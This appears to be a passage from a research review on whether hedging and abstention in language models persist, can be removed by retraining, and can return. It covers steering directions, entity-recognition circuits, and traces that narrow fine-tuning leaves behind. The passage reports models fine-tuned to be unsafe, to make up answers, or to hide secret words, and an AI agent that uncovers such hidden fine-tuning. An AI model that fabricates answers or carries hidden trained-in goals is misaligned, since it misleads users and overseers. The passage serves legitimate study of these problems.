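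This ratio may not apply to real retraining, because the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data may have an outsized effect. The theorem also depends on assumptions about how probability is spread within each dataset, which the researchers name as their main theoretical limitation. The result is different in a simpler case, where the datasets share no responses and the model's probabilities match the mixture exactly. New data that makes up 1 per cent of the total then lowers the probability of every old response by 1 per cent, whichever dataset it came from.

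In their first experiment, Ji, Wang and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on replies from later ones, and later versions on replies from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, training the second version on the first version's replies gave a loss of 0.159, and the reverse gave 0.202. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss might also mean that earlier versions write more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

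The second experiment tested whether more training makes a behaviour less stable. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe replies. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

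Supervised training changes log-odds fastest when the old behaviour is most common, so the curve would fall steeply and then slow even without a pull towards pretraining. The part of the result that best supports elasticity is that the models with the most positive training ended up lowest. This effect alone cannot explain that crossing, because under it a model that started higher would always stay higher.

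But the negative reviews trained the models to write negatively, and the unsafe replies trained them to be unsafe. The experiment shows that a small amount of opposing data can quickly reverse a behaviour. A model that returned to its pretraining habits after training on unrelated text would be better evidence of an attractor.

Models also retain traces of earlier training after their original behaviour returns. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until their scores matched those of the original model, and measured the probability they gave to the first round's training data. The probabilities still differed depending on each model's training history. Models with a longer first round also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining cannot fully explain this, because it would return every model to the same state.

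If elasticity is right, its effect on a hedge would depend on where the hedge came from. Abstention learned from a few thousand post-training examples should be easy to disrupt, as it was when models were trained only for right answers. A habit of writing "I think" learned from the pretraining text should be more likely to return. A correction to either would rest on the smallest dataset, so further training could undo it first.

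### A direction for sounding unsure

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that how much doubt a reply expresses can be adjusted separately from what the model knows. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked three open models factual questions and had a larger model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They then found an uncertainty direction, much as Dabas and colleagues found a refusal direction, by comparing a model's activity at the end of the questions that got the most doubtful answers with its activity at the end of those that got the least doubtful. Adding this direction to the model's activity made its answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others. Since the direction comes from activity at the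 end of the question, the tone of the answer seems to be partly settled before the first word appears.

How doubtful the model sounded was only moderately related to how much its answers varied in meaning when the researchers asked the same question repeatedly. The average correlation was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 for Mistral 7B. Ji, Yu and colleagues then used the direction to bring expressed doubt closer to this variation. The correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.60, and the answers changed as follows:

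| Model | Steering | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 48.5% | 19.1% | 32.4% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 46.4% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 45.3% | 7.8% | 46.9% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 43.4% | 21.2% | 35.4% | 45% |

On balance, about three-quarters of the additional abstentions in Llama and six-sevenths of those in Mistral replaced errors, so steering can add warranted hedges. The evidence that it can remove unwarranted ones is less complete. Negative steering made answers sound surer, but there was no matching test of which hedges disappeared.

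If a single direction in a model's activations controls hedging, retraining could remove hedges simply by shifting the activations along it. Suppose a model hedges whenever its component along the direction is above zero, and that the component is 1 on easy questions and 3 on hard ones. Lowering every component by 2 would remove only the unwarranted hedges, which are those on easy questions. Lowering them by 4 would remove all the hedges but keep the difference between easy and hard questions, and raising them by 4 again would bring all the hedges back. Kumaran and colleagues both raised and lowered Gemma's abstention rate by steering it, although their vector was meant to represent confidence.

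Steering shows that a direction can control hedging, but not that ordinary retraining uses that direction. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that a direction for truthfulness stayed much the same, while the direction for refusal changed. This suggests that abstentions based on knowledge rely on something already present before post-training, while refusals depend more on what post-training adds.

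The closest test on hedging itself trained a model in the opposite direction from the one a developer would want. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) fine-tuned a model on factual questions until it made up answers where it had previously admitted ignorance. A small amount of honesty training restored the admissions within a few steps, and probes of the fine-tuned model could still separate questions it could answer from those it could not. Together, these results make it likely that fine-tuning suppressed the old behaviour rather than erased it. The quick recovery alone would be weak evidence, since supervised training can quickly teach any model to write "I don't know".

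### A default that familiarity switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. A group of internal features, or patterns of activity, is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this group and the model answers. The model declines to answer a question about the unknown Michael Batkin because the default features stay active.

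The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently claimed that he played chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan had a weaker effect, only sometimes producing words that suggested doubt. The model can also invent an answer without intervention if it recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity well enough to recall facts about it.

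Retraining could change this mechanism at several points. It could weaken the default itself, so the model would answer questions about both Jordan and Batkin. It could make familiarity suppress the default more strongly, which would remove unwarranted abstentions on well-known subjects but increase errors about people whose names are merely familiar. It could also improve the model's ability to recognise what it knows, which would reduce both problems. All three changes would earn a reward for answering easy questions equally well, and the first may be the simplest.

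If training takes that route, the recognition features could survive unused, and restoring the default would bring back selective abstention. Hedging would then be easy both to remove and to recover. The researchers studied a finished model, so this is a prediction about retraining. Anthropic also says that the method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be artefacts.

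### Traces of the retraining itself

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it is surprisingly easy to inspect a narrowly fine-tuned model and see what changed. They studied 33 models whose fine-tuning had taught them false facts or secret words, or made them favour cats or give bad advice. For each one, they ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model and its original version, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

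The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. Translating the differences into words gave terms such as "culinary" for a model with false beliefs about baking. Adding the differences to the model's activity made it write text like its training data. An AI agent that had this evidence and could ask the model five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without the evidence, it did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions.

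Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When the researchers cancelled this constant signal, the models predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially, although one model learned the false facts less well.

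Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chat models, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training. The warning applies to a study that planted hedging with a few thousand "I don't know" replies and then trained it out. The planted hedging might be unusually simple, and so easier to find and reverse than hedging that a model learned alongside many other behaviours. A readable trace would also show only what the latest training had taught, so the mechanism behind the old hedging could still be present.

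### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained hedging into a model, trained it out under a new objective, and then compared how much training it took to bring hedging back with how much it took to teach it to a model that had never learned it. Researchers could start such an experiment with two copies of one base model and give both the same broad post-training, except that the first copy's data would include hedged replies. They would then train both copies on the new objective, which rewards right answers and penalises unwarranted hedges, until the two hedged at the same low rate.

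The researchers would next train both copies on the same small set of hedged examples about one subject, and count how many examples each needed before it hedged on half the hard questions about other subjects. If the copy with a history of hedging needed 200 examples and the other needed 1,000, the first would have retained enough from its earlier training to replace 800 examples, or four-fifths of what the other needed. If both needed 1,000, this test would have found no sign of the old habit. The two copies would have to start with matching hedging rates on the test questions as well as overall, because saturation could otherwise hide or exaggerate the difference.

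Counting hedges on easy questions separately would show whether unwarranted hedging returned along with the warranted kind. The researchers could also continue training both copies on unrelated text that contains no hedges. If hedging rose only in the first copy, it would be returning without being taught, which is a more serious problem for a developer than hedging that someone has to restore on purpose.

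The second copy would still have been exposed to hedging in pretraining, since ordinary text is full of phrases like "I think" and "perhaps". A small model pretrained on text without those phrases, like the story model trained without twists, could show how much any quick recovery depends on that earlier exposure.
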